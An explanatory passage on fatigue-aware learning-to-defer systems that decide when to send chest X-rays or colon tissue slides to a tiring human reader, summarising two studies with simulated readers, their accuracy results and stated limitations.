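Most trained deferral rules treat a reader's accuracy as constant. Mou and colleagues built one that tracks changes in accuracy over time, using the time step and whether the reader's recent answers were correct. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy fell during each working day and partly recovered after a break. They took this pattern from a study of trainee radiologists but exaggerated the changes to make differences between methods easier to see.

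When the simulated reader was tired, the system kept more images for the AI. The system's average AUC over 14 findings was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for a rule that ignored the time. It gained most on findings that the AI alone recognised poorly, such as fractures.

Such a system learns about the reader only from the images it defers. If it stops deferring because the reader seems tired, it gets no evidence that the reader has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional image to check. Feedback in cancer screening may also arrive months too late to show how tired someone is today, though this may matter less than it seems. In tests on everyday photographs, removing the feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points, because the usual daily pattern already predicted most of the change.

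Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, used only simulated readers, whose accuracy depended on how many images they had already received. Accuracy rises briefly while the reader warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. With values from the middle of the ranges used for slides of colon tissue, a reader is right on about 89% of slides after reading 20 and about 70% after reading 60.

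With the same cost ratio as before, the cut-off would rise from 13% to 32% over those 40 slides. A slide with a 20% chance of an AI error should go to the reader early in the session but stay with the AI later. Each deferral also makes the reader slightly less accurate on every later slide, so a system should sometimes leave a borderline slide with the AI to preserve the reader's accuracy on harder ones.

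Zhang and colleagues combined this with a limit on the number of deferrals. During training, the penalty for a deferral rises whenever the system exceeds the limit, much like λ in the rule for a fixed daily capacity. Their system was more accurate than four existing methods at every deferral rate tested. However, the simulated readers made mistakes at random, regardless of the slide. Real readers are more likely to be wrong on difficult slides, which are the ones a deferral rule sends them.
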